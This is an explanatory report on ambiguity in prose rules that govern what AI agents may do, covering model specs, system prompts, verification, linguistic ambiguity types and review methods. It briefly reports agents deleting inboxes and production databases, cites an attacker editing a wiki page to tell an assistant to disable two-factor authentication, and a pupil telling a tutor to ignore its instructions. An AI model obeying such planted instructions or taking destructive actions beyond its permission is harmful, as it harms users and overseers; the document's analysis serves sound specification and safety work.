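# Ambiguity in natural-language specifications of what an AI agent may do

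## What is a permitted-behaviour specification, and what would it take to verify one?

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots, connected to software tools that let it act, for example by reading an inbox, sending a payment or deleting a file. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on enforcing rules on agents, describes this as a loop. A control program gives the model the user's task and a record of everything done so far. The model outputs either a tool call, which is a request to run one tool on particular inputs, or a decision that the task is complete. If it outputs a tool call, the control program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and repeats the loop. People may see little of this while it happens. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues,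 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes "limited human supervision" in its definition of an agent.

Agents have already emptied users' inboxes and deleted production databases, according to Tiffany and colleagues, so the people who deploy them write rules. A permitted-behaviour specification is the whole set of statements, in prose or in logic, about what an agent may, must and must not do. Each rule in it is a clause. Most clauses are ordinary sentences, which can be ambiguous. Software engineers have long dealt with this problem, and Berry, in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents*, names ambiguity as a major cause of programmers building the wrong system.

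### Where the permissions are written

Part of the specification is in the user's request. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, a payment is legitimate if the user typed "refund the person who sent me money last week" but theft if the user typed "summarize my inbox". Neither request contains the word "may", so the agent has to infer that the payment is permitted in the first case and prohibited in the second. Short requests leave a lot to infer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, includes the case of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it.

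The operator, the business that builds a product on a model, usually writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. The user may never see these instructions. OpenAI calls the operator the "developer". In one of OpenAI's invented examples, a shop called Acme tells its assistant not to bring up other stores unprompted, and to steer customers who ask about them back to Acme's products. Real system prompts are similar. An analysis in Lawfare describes them as dry and fairly straightforward, and quotes a line from the prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about leaving out bullet points and headers when a person asks for minimal formatting.

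Agents often receive company policy through a reference to a separate document. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user says the IT department has put new security procedures on the internal wiki and asks the assistant to follow them. The wiki page then becomes part of what governs the agent, although its author presumably wrote it for colleagues. In the example, an attacker has also edited the page to add an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication.

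The company that trains a model may also write a document setting out how the model should behave everywhere. Examples are Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec, a new version of which came out on 29 October 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the length of Anthropic's document at over 35,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than ten times that of the published Opus 4.5 system prompt. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Anthropic distinguishes the same three parties, which it calls Anthropic, operators and end users.

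The ranking determines who can override a clause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, with one exception that affects agents. OpenAI moved its section on controlling side effects, such as deleting files and spending money, from the root level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to the user level, where a user can override it by explicit instruction. This may make little practical difference, since users could already authorise most of these actions.

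Neither company presents its document as a description of how its models actually behave. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says it covers the model, not the whole product, which also includes usage policies, monitoring and other layers.

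Technical permissions work differently because machines enforce them. Before an agent can use a mailbox or a database, some service has to grant it access, commonly through OAuth, a standard for issuing programs with digital tokens that open particular resources. Whether a token covers the delete function is not open to interpretation. But these permissions are coarse. For the refund request, Tiffany and colleagues work out that the agent needs at least two tools, one for listing transactions and one for sending money. An agent that holds both can send any amount to any account. Booth and colleagues ask for public comment on the related problem of how to give an agent "least privilege", meaning no more access than its task needs, when nobody can fully predict which actions the task will need.

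Prose covers the details that access controls cannot express, and the two often appear together. The 2025 Model Spec suggests recording the limits of a task in a form with separate fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, followed by a free-text field for additional details. A program can compare a price with the maximum, but a reader has to interpret the free text.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, incompleteness and conflict

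A prose clause can go wrong in several ways that need different repairs, though people tend to call them all "unclear". One request from the 2025 Model Spec shows two of these. A user wants a business trip from San Francisco to London "for March 15-18" and tells the assistant to go ahead and book everything through a saved travel account.

A statement is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings, even for a reader who knows the context. The dates here have two, both exact, because flights from San Francisco to London generally land the next day. The user may want to leave on the 15th, or may need to leave on the 14th for a meeting in London on the 15th. In the reply that OpenAI marks as correct, the assistant assumes the user wants to arrive on the 15th and asks the user to confirm the plan before booking.

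The budget is a case of incompleteness, meaning that the statement leaves out something the agent needs to apply it. The user never gave a spending limit, so the agent can't find one by rereading the statement. The assistant in OpenAI's example proposes $4,000.

A word is vague when it has borderline cases. Another user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from "newsletters I don't read". "Read" has only one plausible meaning here, but a newsletter that the user opens twice a year could count as read or unread. The approved reply offers to find newsletters the user has not "opened in months". This is easier to test but still vague, because the number of months is unspecified, so the assistant also offers to show the list before it does anything. Ambiguity can be resolved by picking one reading, but removing vagueness requires drawing a line, and for many words, such as "sensitive" or "reasonable",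 the author may have had good reason not to draw one.

In a conflict, the agent cannot obey both clauses, even though each may be clear by itself. In OpenAI's example of a maths tutor, the operator's prompt forbids giving a pupil the answer or the full solution, but the pupil tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and solve the problem step by step. OpenAI ranks the operator's instruction above the user's, so the assistant gives a hint. Ranking works well for conflicts but doesn't help with the other three faults, since an ambiguous clause remains ambiguous whatever its rank.

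### Verification and validation

Checking an agent against its specification requires a trace, which is an ordered record of the agent's actions and the events around them. A trace includes each tool call, with its inputs and result, and each message from the user.

Verification is checking that behaviour satisfies the specification as written. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, put the task in one line:

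$$\pi \models \varphi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's plan, a finite sequence of actions $(a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n)$; $\varphi$ is a safety property in a formal language; and the symbol between them means "satisfies". The check can run before the agent acts, while it acts, or afterwards on the trace. Tiffany and colleagues similarly treat a policy as a test on whole sequences of tool calls and their results. An ideal policy would admit every sequence that properly carries out the user's task and reject all others.

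In the formula $\pi \models \varphi$, the specification $\varphi$ is given. Validation checks that the specification expresses what its author meant, which the formula cannot show because it has no term for the author's meaning.

The London trip shows that an agent can comply with a rule and still fail the user. Suppose the user has a meeting on the morning of 15 March, and an engineer turns the request into a rule that the outbound flight must leave San Francisco on 15 March. The agent books a flight for that date, and a program compares the dates and correctly reports that the agent complied. But the user lands on the 16th and misses the meeting. Rerunning the program or using a better one wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the rule.

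Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their system, Sapien, which uses a language model to write a formal policy from the user's request and then blocks any tool call outside that policy. If the user asks for the wrong file to be deleted, Sapien won't block the deletion, because the request covers it. If the request is vague or ambiguous, Sapien produces a broad policy that might permit harmful calls. Translating prose into logic can also introduce errors, even when nothing is wrong with the prose. Dantas and colleagues observe that language models often produce formulas that are correct in form but wrong in meaning. They say this creates false assurance, because people trust a check that passes even though the formula doesn't express the intended rule.

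A single test can mix the two questions. OpenAI publishes test scenarios meant to show both where its models depart from the Model Spec and whether they interpret the text as OpenAI intended. When a model fails a scenario, the fault may lie with the model or with the Spec's wording. OpenAI lists "ambiguities where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior" among the regular reasons it revises the Spec, and it expects the consequences of ambiguity to get worse as models act more on their own.

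Even if better models grasp what people mean, careful wording will still matter for verification. OpenAI is partly relying on models' understanding. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its announcement of the October 2026 version, calls for models that exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Such judgment may well make agents more useful, but it does not make them easier to verify, because in those situations a checker has no clause to compare their behaviour with.

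### Three ways to check a trace

The oldest method is for a person to read the trace alongside the rule. People bring knowledge that is in neither text, such as that a user's "go ahead" referred to a different file, but they are slow and get tired. The 2025 Model Spec warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything, and Tiffany and colleagues chose not to send blocked calls to the user because that would leave enforcement to the user.

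A model judge, a language model asked to decide whether behaviour complied with a rule in prose, can do the reading instead. Sapien includes a narrow version, in which a policy can ask a model one yes-or-no question about particular texts when no code can test a property, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Tiffany and colleagues describe this as a best-effort measure. A judge can assess any clause that a person could, and in far more cases, but it also has to decide what the clause means, and a yes-or-no answer does not show how it interpreted the clause.

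The remaining option is a program. To decide whether a trace obeys the rules, a program needs a formal specification, which states them in a language with exact semantics. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, is a common choice. Sapien uses an extended form of regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text. If a policy puts `read_inbox` before `send_email`, Sapien blocks all emails until the agent has read the inbox. The program always gives the same verdict on the same trace, and does so quickly enough to stop a call before it runs.

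The program needs predicates, which are yes-or-no properties such as "the agent has read the inbox", and someone has to ground each one by tying it to something the system can observe. Reading an inbox is easy to ground because the tool call is in the trace. "The user has approved" is harder. It might mean a click on a button, the word "yes" in a chat, or a general permission given earlier, and someone has to choose a meaning before the program can run.

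### A rule that looks clear

An operator might put the following clause in the system prompt of an agent that helps with office files:

> The agent may delete files in the project folder or archive them after the user has approved.

The sentence has one subject, two familiar actions, a place and a condition. It has no obviously vague word like "reasonable", and nothing in it conflicts with anything else. The choice between the two actions matters because a user can get an archived file back but may not be able to recover a deleted one. In the newsletter example, OpenAI has the assistant offer to archive old promotional emails for this reason. Most people who write a sentence like this would move on to the next clause, but Berry strongly emphasizes the trouble caused by common words and constructions that seem unambiguous.

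Suppose the trace shows that the agent listed the contents of the project folder, deleted three old drafts and told the user it had finished. The user had approved nothing. Whether a person, a model judge or a program judges that trace, the verdict depends on whether the wording of the specification requires approval for deletion.

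## In what ways can a rule about an agent be ambiguous?

The clause about deleting and archiving files has two readings because its last phrase, "after the user has approved", can apply to both actions or to archiving alone. On the first reading, the agent needed approval before it deleted the three drafts. On the second, it could delete freely and needed approval only to archive. That would be an odd policy, since archiving is the safer action, but the grammar allows it. A reader who knows that deleted files are hard to recover will probably assume that both actions need approval and may never notice the other reading.

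*From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003), a handbook for people who draft software requirements and contracts, describes four classes of ambiguity from linguistics: lexical, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic. One sentence can belong to several classes. The handbook's examples concern aircraft, cash machines and office doors, but they can be adapted to rules for agents with little change.

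### Ambiguities in the wording

Lexical ambiguity occurs when a word has more than one meaning. An operator who writes "the agent may post approved invoices" could mean that the agent may enter them in the accounts or mail them to customers. Berry and colleagues repeat a figure, credited to the Oxford English Dictionary, that the 500 most used English words have an average of 23 meanings each. Context usually rules out the irrelevant ones. *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001) points out that related meanings cause more trouble than unrelated ones, such as the two meanings of "bank", because it takes more context to separate them. One of its examples is a requirement that an alarm "is turned off" when the user presses two buttons, which could mean silencing the current alarm or preventing future ones. Similarly, a rule that an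 agent "must turn off notifications when the user objects" could require the agent to silence current notifications or to prevent future ones.

Syntactic ambiguity arises when the same words fit more than one grammatical structure. The deletion clause contains an attachment ambiguity, in which a phrase could belong to either of two parts of the sentence. In the handbook's example, "The police shot the rioters with guns", either side may have had the guns. Similarly, "contact customers with the billing tool" could tell an agent to use the tool, or to contact only the customers who have it. Coordination ambiguity involves "and" and "or". If an agent "may read archived emails and contracts", it may have access to every contract or only to the archived ones. With two conjunctions in a sentence, the grouping matters too:

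> The agent must ask before paying an invoice that is from a new supplier and over $500 or marked urgent.

On one reading of the rule, the agent must ask when the supplier is new and the invoice is either over $500 or urgent. On the other, it must ask about every urgent invoice, and also about any invoice over $500 from a new supplier. Only the second reading requires it to ask about an urgent $20 invoice from a supplier the company has used for ten years. Logic and most programming languages group "and" before "or", which gives the second reading. Berry and colleagues warn that nobody can assume English works this way unless the writer and the reader have agreed on it.

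Semantic ambiguity can remain after the reader has settled the words and the grammar. A common cause is scope, meaning which of two operators such as "all", "a" or "not" applies first. "The agent must not open all attachments" can prohibit opening any attachment, or only opening every one of them. Plurals can also leave it unclear whether an amount applies to each item or to the total. One of the handbook's authors took two envelopes to a post office, where the clerk weighed them and said that both cost $1.50. The author handed over $2.00 and expected change, but the clerk wanted $3.00. An agent's spending limit can be ambiguous in the same way. Under the rule "purchases must stay below $500", ten purchases of $400 are allowed if the limit applies to each purchase, but exceed it by $3,500 if it applies to the total.

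Referential ambiguity affects pronouns and other expressions that refer to something mentioned earlier. If an agent "must scan attachments to old emails before it deletes them", "them" could mean the emails or just the attachments. The word "not" can also refer back. Suppose a policy reads: "If the invoice matches an order, the agent checks the supplier's bank details. If they are correct, it pays. If not, it rejects the invoice." The last sentence might cover an invoice that matches no order, or the policy might have no rule for that invoice.

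A sentence is pragmatically ambiguous when its meaning depends on the situation in which someone uses it, as with words such as "now", "here" and "today". In "The agent may use files uploaded today", "today" might mean the day the operator wrote the prompt, the day the conversation began or the day the agent acts. The last two can differ if a long task runs past midnight. System prompts are especially prone to this ambiguity because an operator writes the prompt once and the agent applies it in many later conversations.

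A vague word has one meaning, but its limits are unclear. Berry and colleagues call a requirement vague if it is unclear how to measure whether the system has met it. They add that such words often depend on a comparison. A transfer that is large for a household can be trivial for a bank, so a rule about "large transfers" needs a point of comparison as well as a threshold.

Adding a number does not always make a rule clear, either. "Refunds up to $100 need no approval" may or may not cover a refund of exactly $100. The handbook classifies a similar sentence as ambiguous in one place and vague in another, which suggests that its categories are hard to apply, even within the handbook itself. Ambiguity seems the better label, since the sentence has just two readings and both are exact.

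Some imprecision is harmless. "The agent may email a colleague" does not specify which colleague, but if the operator meant any colleague, nobody has to choose between readings. Berry et al. call this "generality" and leave it out of their list of faults.

### Ambiguities that need knowledge of the system

A rule can also have several readings that are not apparent from its wording. The best-known example comes from the software engineers Parnas, Asmis and Madey, and both Kamsties and colleagues and the handbook retell it. It is a requirement to shut off a water tank's pumps if the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level varied continuously, so the engineers needed a way to reduce four seconds of changing measurements to one number. They could have used the mean, the median, the minimum or the root mean square (the square root of the average of the squared levels).

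Suppose measurements taken one second apart are 106, 107, 99 and 108 metres. The mean is 105, the median is 106.5 and the root mean square is just over 105. A system using any of these would stop the pumps, but one using the minimum, 99, would keep them running. The engineers who built the real system interpreted the rule as referring to the minimum and did not notice that they had made a choice. With large, rapid waves in the tank, the water could reach a dangerous height without triggering the shut-off.

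This is domain ambiguity, which only someone who knows the application or the system can see. The engineers settled on one reading without noticing that there were others, a mistake called unconscious disambiguation. Berry and colleagues admit that they too saw no ambiguity in the rule and assumed it meant the minimum. The text leading up to the rule did not mention waves, and in still water all four readings give the same result. Once they knew about the waves, they concluded that the tank needed the root mean square.

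An operator could easily write the same kind of rule about money, such as "pause the agent if its spending remains above $10 a minute for more than ten minutes". If the agent spends in bursts, with idle minutes while it waits for a tool or a user, a monitor that uses the minimum will never pause it, but one that uses the mean will if the bursts are large enough. An operator who has never looked at the agent's spending minute by minute has no reason to notice the ambiguity.

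The deletion clause also has domain ambiguities. "Delete" could mean moving a file to a recycle bin or erasing it. If the project folder is on a shared drive, deleting a file there may also remove it from colleagues' computers. If the folder contains shortcuts to files stored elsewhere, "files in the project folder" could include those files or only the shortcuts.

Kamsties and colleagues divide these ambiguities by the kind of knowledge that exposes them. Some depend on the application. "Generate a dial tone" is clear within one country but not in an international telephone system, because national standards for dial tones conflict. An agent that must "apply the statutory notice period" has the same difficulty if the company employs people in several countries. Other ambiguities depend on which part of the system does what. One requirement is that the doors of a lift "never open at a floor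 unless the lift is stationary". This could describe a mechanical lock the lift already has or instruct the programmer to add a check to the software. Similarly, "payments never go out unless two managers have signed" could be a fact about the bank's software or a duty for the agent. If the operator expects the agent to check for signatures and the agent relies on the bank, a payment can go out with no signatures.

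In one requirements document, Kamsties and colleagues report 4 linguistic ambiguities, which any attentive reader could spot, and 54 that only a reader who knew the context could spot. They say context-dependent ambiguities were also the majority in the other documents they investigated. This imbalance comes partly from their definition, under which a requirement is ambiguous only if it still has several readings for someone who knows the context. That excludes many sentences that can be parsed in two ways but have only one sensible meaning. One document is also weak evidence of the ratio elsewhere, and this one was not a set of rules for an AI agent.

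Conversations about requirements show a similar pattern. In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi simulated 34 interviews in which a customer described a product and an analyst tried to work out its requirements. Eleven of the customers were experts in fields such as medicine and art history, and seven were software engineers. Ferrari played the analyst every time and marked 232 fragments of speech as ambiguous. Lexical, syntactic and semantic signs accounted for only a small part of these. Most of the ambiguities came from context, particularly from what the analyst already believed about the product.

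Some of the misunderstandings would be hard to catch in any text. A customer who wanted an automatic baby swing asked for "something that can change". The analyst took this to mean a change in speed and moved on. The analyst realised that the customer meant direction only when the customer later described sequences of movements in different directions.

Ferrari and colleagues use "ambiguity" more broadly than most authors. They include cases in which the analyst could find no meaning, for example because the customer used an unfamiliar technical term. These made up 30% of the ambiguities in interviews with the experts and 24% in interviews with the software engineers. Cases in which the analyst saw two or more acceptable meanings made up another 24% with the software engineers. The researchers warn that this was not a rigorous empirical study. The analyst also did the marking, so the figures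 omit misreadings that went unnoticed. The interviews support the view that context causes most misunderstandings, but not a precise estimate of how many.

Someone who has only the text can find only some of these ambiguities. A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, can list both attachments of "after the user has approved" without any information about what a file is. It can also list the nouns that a pronoun might refer to and the possible groupings of "and" and "or". A word list can pick out "appropriate" and "large". But finding the ambiguity in the water tank example requires knowing that the water has waves, and finding it in the spending rule requires knowing how the agent spends. Lexical ambiguity is in between. A dictionary lists the meanings of "post", but deciding which of them the rule could plausibly mean requires some knowledge of the business.

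### "May", "may not", "must", "only" and "unless"

In a rule about an agent, "may" can express permission or possibility. In a system prompt, "the agent may contact the user's bank" grants permission, but in a notice to users the same words could be a warning. To avoid this ambiguity, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission reserve "may" for permission and require "can" for ability and possibility in their shared drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2021).

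"May not" is even more ambiguous. "The agent may not send the weekly summary" could forbid the agent to send the summary, allow the agent to skip it, or warn that it might not arrive. The 2018 edition of the ISO/IEC rules defined "may not" as "it is not required that", which is nearly the opposite of how most people would read it in a rule. *Keyword Guidelines for OASIS Specifications and Standards* (Durusau and Knight, 2021), a guide for another standards body, adopted that definition in April 2021. A month later, the next edition of the ISO/IEC rules removed it and ruled out negative permissions altogether.

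Menzies (2021), a production manager at the International Electrotechnical Commission, said in a webinar that a search for "may not" in standards showed that most uses were ambiguous or wrong. In one, lower-priority transactions "may not pass transactions of a higher priority flow", and Menzies asks whether this is a permission or a possibility. In another, two levels of a model "may not be omitted", which could also be a requirement. Both sentences come from published technical standards, whose writers had drafting rules to follow, unlike the typical writer of a system prompt.

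Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, defined a short list of words for the documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. MUST marks an absolute requirement and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to do otherwise, but anyone who does so has to understand and weigh the consequences first. MAY means that something is "truly optional", and the list does not include MAY NOT.

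Even this list was ambiguous. Bradner wrote that authors "often" capitalise the words, so readers could not tell whether a lowercase "must" had the special meaning. Twenty years later, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) specified that the words have their defined meanings only when capitalised and otherwise keep their normal English meanings. Leiba also noted that a sentence can be binding without using any of the key words.

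Borrowing these conventions for an agent would be risky unless the specification states which set applies. Bradner's MUST creates a requirement, but the ISO/IEC rules use "shall" for requirements and keep "must" for constraints that come from outside the document, as in "all fish must maintain a balance of salt and water". An agent that reads "transfers must clear within two days" could therefore take it as an order or as a fact about banks. An operator who types MUST in capitals for emphasis has not invoked Bradner's definitions, because both Bradner and Leiba tell authors to do that with a sentence near the beginning of the document.

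Moving "only" within a rule changes the rule's meaning. Berry and colleagues cite an essay in which Peter Neumann lists fifteen variations of a sentence about secret users who may write secret data, made by moving "only" through it. An everyday rule such as "the agent may only read files in the project folder" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the agent may read those files but not change them, or that it may not read any other files.

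The handbook insists that "only" belongs directly before the word it limits, which would mean that the agent may read but not change anything. But the handbook also accepts that most English speakers put "only" before the verb whatever they mean by it. Misunderstandings arise when one person follows the rule and the other doesn't, and the author of a prompt has no obvious way to find out which habit the agent will follow.

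A rule containing "unless" can be ambiguous about what happens once its condition is met. "The agent must not share the report unless the manager agrees" clearly forbids sharing without agreement. If the manager does agree, that may be enough to permit sharing, or it may lift only this prohibition and leave others in force. The difference matters if another clause requires, say, a check by the legal department. If agreement is enough, the two clauses conflict, and the agent needs to know which takes priority. If agreement only lifts this prohibition, the clauses don't conflict and the agent must satisfy both.

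### "May delete or archive"

Suppose a shorter clause allows an agent to "delete or archive old drafts". Most people would conclude that the agent may delete them, that it may archive them, and that the choice is up to the agent. Philosophers and linguists call this free choice permission. It has proved surprisingly difficult to capture in deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* connects to law, business organisations and security systems. Write $P(A)$ for "$A$ is permissible". The standard system contains this law:

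$$P(A \lor B) \leftrightarrow P(A) \lor P(B)$$

According to this law, if the agent may delete or archive, then at least one of the two is permissible. It does not follow that both are. The obvious repair is to add the missing inference as a new law:

$$P(A \lor B) \rightarrow P(A) \land P(B)$$

Adding the new law to the standard system would make any single permission grant every other. Let $A$ be archiving a draft and $B$ be emailing it to a newspaper, and suppose the agent may do $A$. The standard system already allows the step from $P(A)$ to $P(A \lor B)$, because archiving the draft is one way of making "archive or email" true. The new law then gives $P(B)$, so the agent may email the draft to a newspaper. The same argument works for any other pair of actions.

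Negative sentences add to the difficulty. The paper *Expressing permission* gives the example "Members may not vote for Anderson or Brady", which people understand as ruling out both candidates. It shows that the standard logic gets this right. If "may $A$ or $B$" simply meant that both are permissible, its negation would mean only that at least one is not. The rule "The agent may not email customers or suppliers" would then leave the agent free to email one of the two groups, without determining which.

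One response is to keep the standard logic and treat free choice as something listeners infer because the speaker mentioned both options. Asher and Bonevac (2005), in *Free choice permission is strong permission*, argue instead that it follows from the meaning of the sentence itself. They observe that the inference is defeasible, meaning further information can cancel it, and they express permission as a conditional in a logic that allows this. For example, if the operator writes that the agent may delete or archive old drafts "depending on the client's contract", the agent can no longer choose freely. It knows that one of the actions is acceptable but has to look up which.

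A rule that permits one action "or" another can leave unclear whether the agent may do both. A support agent that "may refund the customer or send a replacement" has permission for each, but an operator would probably object if it did both for every broken kettle. Berry and colleagues recommend writing "or both" when the author wants to allow the combination.

A permission for a single action can also be ambiguous in scope. "The agent may delete drafts" could mean that all ways of deleting drafts are acceptable or only that some are. The first reading would let the agent destroy the only copy of a contract the night before someone signs it, while the second does not help the agent decide about any particular draft. Most operators presumably mean that deleting a draft is fine in normal circumstances, but they seldom write down what counts as normal.

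### One approval or one for each action

Many operators will want a person to approve risky actions. The rule "every deletion requires an approval" is ambiguous in scope, even though it seems plain. Let $d$ range over deletions and $a$ over approvals, and let $C(a,d)$ mean that $a$ covers $d$. The symbol $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every".

$$\exists a\, \forall d\; C(a,d)$$

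$$\forall d\, \exists a\; C(a,d)$$

According to the first formula, a single approval covers all the deletions. The second requires each deletion to have an approval, which may or may not be the same one. Neither of them expresses the strictest policy, in which every deletion needs an approval of its own. That takes an extra condition:

$$\forall d\, \exists a\; \big(C(a,d) \land \forall d'\,(C(a,d') \rightarrow d' = d)\big)$$

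If the user clicks "approve" once for all forty files and the agent deletes them, the agent satisfies the first two formulas and violates the third. If the user approves each file separately, the agent satisfies the second and third but not the first. A user who wants protection against mistakes probably means the strictest version, while a user with four thousand files to clear almost certainly doesn't.

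The logic doesn't specify when an approval covers a deletion. A user might approve a list of files to delete, and the agent might then find three more that match the description. Or the user might have approved the deletions last Tuesday and edited one of the files since. A linguist can find the scope ambiguity in the sentence, but thinking of these cases requires knowing how the approval button works and what it shows the user.

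### What silence means

No specification mentions every action an agent could take, so the effect of a specification depends partly on how the agent treats unmentioned actions. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two senses of permission. An action is permitted in the weak sense if no rule forbids it, and in the strong sense if an authority has considered it and decided to allow it.

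An agent can behave identically under a weak and a strong permission until someone adds another rule. Suppose the operator's prompt does not mention deletion and the user then writes "don't delete anything". The user has filled a gap without creating a conflict. If the operator had expressly permitted deletion, the agent would have to reconcile the two instructions by deciding whether the operator wanted to guarantee that deletion stays available or merely did not object to it.

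Designers of agents differ in how they handle actions that the rules do not mention. The system that Tiffany and colleagues built blocks any tool call that its policy does not cover. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment when their instructions do not address a situation, so an action is neither allowed nor forbidden just because the instructions omit it.

The choice affects even the clause about the project folder. The clause is a permission. It allows the agent to delete or archive after approval, and it contains no words that forbid deleting before approval. Most readers would supply the prohibition themselves, because otherwise the operator would have had no reason to mention approval. That is a sensible inference, but it is about the operator's purpose and goes beyond the text. Whether the agent broke the rule when it deleted three drafts without asking therefore depends on two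 questions:

| "After the user has approved" applies to | If silence forbids | If silence permits |
|---|---|---|
| deleting and archiving | violation | no violation |
| archiving only | no violation | no violation |

The deletions are a violation under only one of the four combinations. The operator very likely meant that one, but a checker has to get both choices right to reach it.

If every action the clause doesn't mention were forbidden, the agent would also have violated the rule by listing the folder's contents before it deleted anything and by telling the user when it had finished. The operator presumably wants to forbid unmentioned actions that are destructive and permit those that are harmless, and would then need to specify which are which.

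The operator could turn the permission into a prohibition: "The agent must not delete or archive any file in the project folder until the user has approved that action on that file." This rule covers both actions, requires approval for each file, and no longer depends on what silence means for either action. It does not address whether the agent may move a file to another folder and delete it there. The operator would think of that gap only if they knew the agent had a tool for moving files.

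## How much of the ambiguity can reviewers and software tools find?

The simplest way to look for ambiguity is to ask someone to read each clause and say whether it is ambiguous. Kamsties and colleagues point out that the checklists in some published inspection methods contain one item, "is the requirement ambiguous?", and no guidance on how to answer it. They doubt that this helps much, because the main problem with ambiguity is that people are unaware of it. Someone who has settled on one reading of the deletion clause will answer that the clause is clear, so the question works only for a reader who has already seen both readings.

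More useful methods give the reader a task that can reveal a second interpretation, such as writing down what a clause means or working out how it affects another clause.

### Ways of inspecting a specification

Kamsties and colleagues say the most effective method is to give the requirements to several people with different interests in the system, ask each for an interpretation, and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the requirement is ambiguous, even if none of the readers noticed the ambiguity.

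The readers should probably write down what the agent may do in particular cases, because a paraphrase can preserve the ambiguity. Two people might both restate "purchases must stay below $500" as "the agent can't spend $500 or more" and appear to agree. Asking them whether the agent may make ten purchases of $400 would show whether they each apply the limit to single purchases or to the total.

The number of readers matters too. Suppose that a clause has two readings, that a fraction $q$ of all possible readers would choose the less common one, and that $n$ readers work independently. The chance that both readings appear on the panel is

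$$1 - q^n - (1-q)^n$$

If one reader in ten would choose the less common reading, a panel of three exposes the ambiguity 27% of the time, a panel of ten 65%, and a panel of thirty 96%. Kamsties and colleagues consider the method practical only for small sets of requirements, probably because it needs so many readers. Adding readers with the same background may not help. Among the water tank engineers, the probability $q$ of choosing the less common reading was close to zero, and thirty more like them would have chosen the same reading.

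A checklist takes less effort because one person can use it. Kamsties and colleagues replace the general question with specific ones about what a word can refer to. A word may refer to a whole class of things or to one member of it. "Cancel the newsletter" could tell an agent to cancel this month's issue or to stop the newsletter for good. A word may also refer to a process or to its product. "The user must approve the translation" could require approval before the agent starts translating or after the user reads the result. The checklist also covers words such as "before", "after" and "last", which can refer to more than one earlier event.

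Checklists work less well for ambiguities that involve clauses several pages apart. For these, Kamsties and colleagues use scenario-based reading, in which the reviewer builds something from the document, here an interaction table, and answers questions about it. For each requirement, the reviewer lists every other requirement that is a precondition for it, affects it or adds to it, and describes the relation in a few words. The reviewer has found an ambiguity if they can't tell whether two requirements are related, which requirement a relation points to, or what kind of relation it is.

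Their worked example is a safety system for a nuclear power plant. An operator can block the system's actions by pressing a "Block" button, and another requirement permits "a manual block" only if the pressure is below a threshold. When the reviewer tries to describe how these are related, they find that the threshold could restrict either pressing the button or the blocked state that follows. The requirements therefore don't specify whether the block must end if the pressure later rises above the threshold.

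The same problem can arise with an agent that makes payments, as in this table for three invented clauses:

| Clause | Related clauses |
|---|---|
| A. The agent asks for approval before each payment. | B suspends A. |
| B. The user can turn on automatic mode, which suspends approvals. | C restricts B, but it is unclear whether C restricts turning the mode on or leaving it on. |
| C. Automatic mode is permitted only if the agent has spent less than $200. | C depends on the payments in A, but it is unclear whether payments from earlier tasks count. |

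Each clause seems clear enough by itself, but it is unclear how they apply together when the agent, in automatic mode, makes the payment that takes its spending past $200.

Kamsties and colleagues also derive checklists from modelling languages, which are notations for describing how software works. Their main example is the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a widely used set of diagrams. UML has separate symbols for an action that happens once, when a system enters a state, and an activity that continues while the system stays in that state. English often doesn't make this distinction. "Raise an alert" can mean sounding an alarm once or keeping it on, and "notify the user when the budget runs out" can mean sending one message or several.

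To build the checklist, someone goes through the official description of the modelling language and looks for places where one English phrase could be represented in several ways. Each becomes a question that reviewers can answer without drawing any diagrams. Kamsties and colleagues needed one to three days per language. They found seven types of ambiguity using part of UML and eleven using SCR, a language for specifying control systems.

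An agent's list of tools could probably serve the same purpose. A reviewer would go through the list and ask which clauses cover each tool. This would give reviewers some of the system knowledge they need to see domain ambiguities, but the experiments of Kamsties and colleagues are much older than such agents and don't test the idea.

### What reviewers find and miss

Kamsties and colleagues tested their methods on students at two German universities. Teams of three reviewers, spending 4.5 hours in total, found 18% of the ambiguities with the general technique and 25% in the same time with one tailored to the type of system. Translating the document into a specification language exposed only 9%.

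Even the best method missed three-quarters of the ambiguities. The true share missed may be higher, because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers counted them, and their total can't include any that nobody noticed. But the participants were students, and experienced reviewers who knew the system might have found more.

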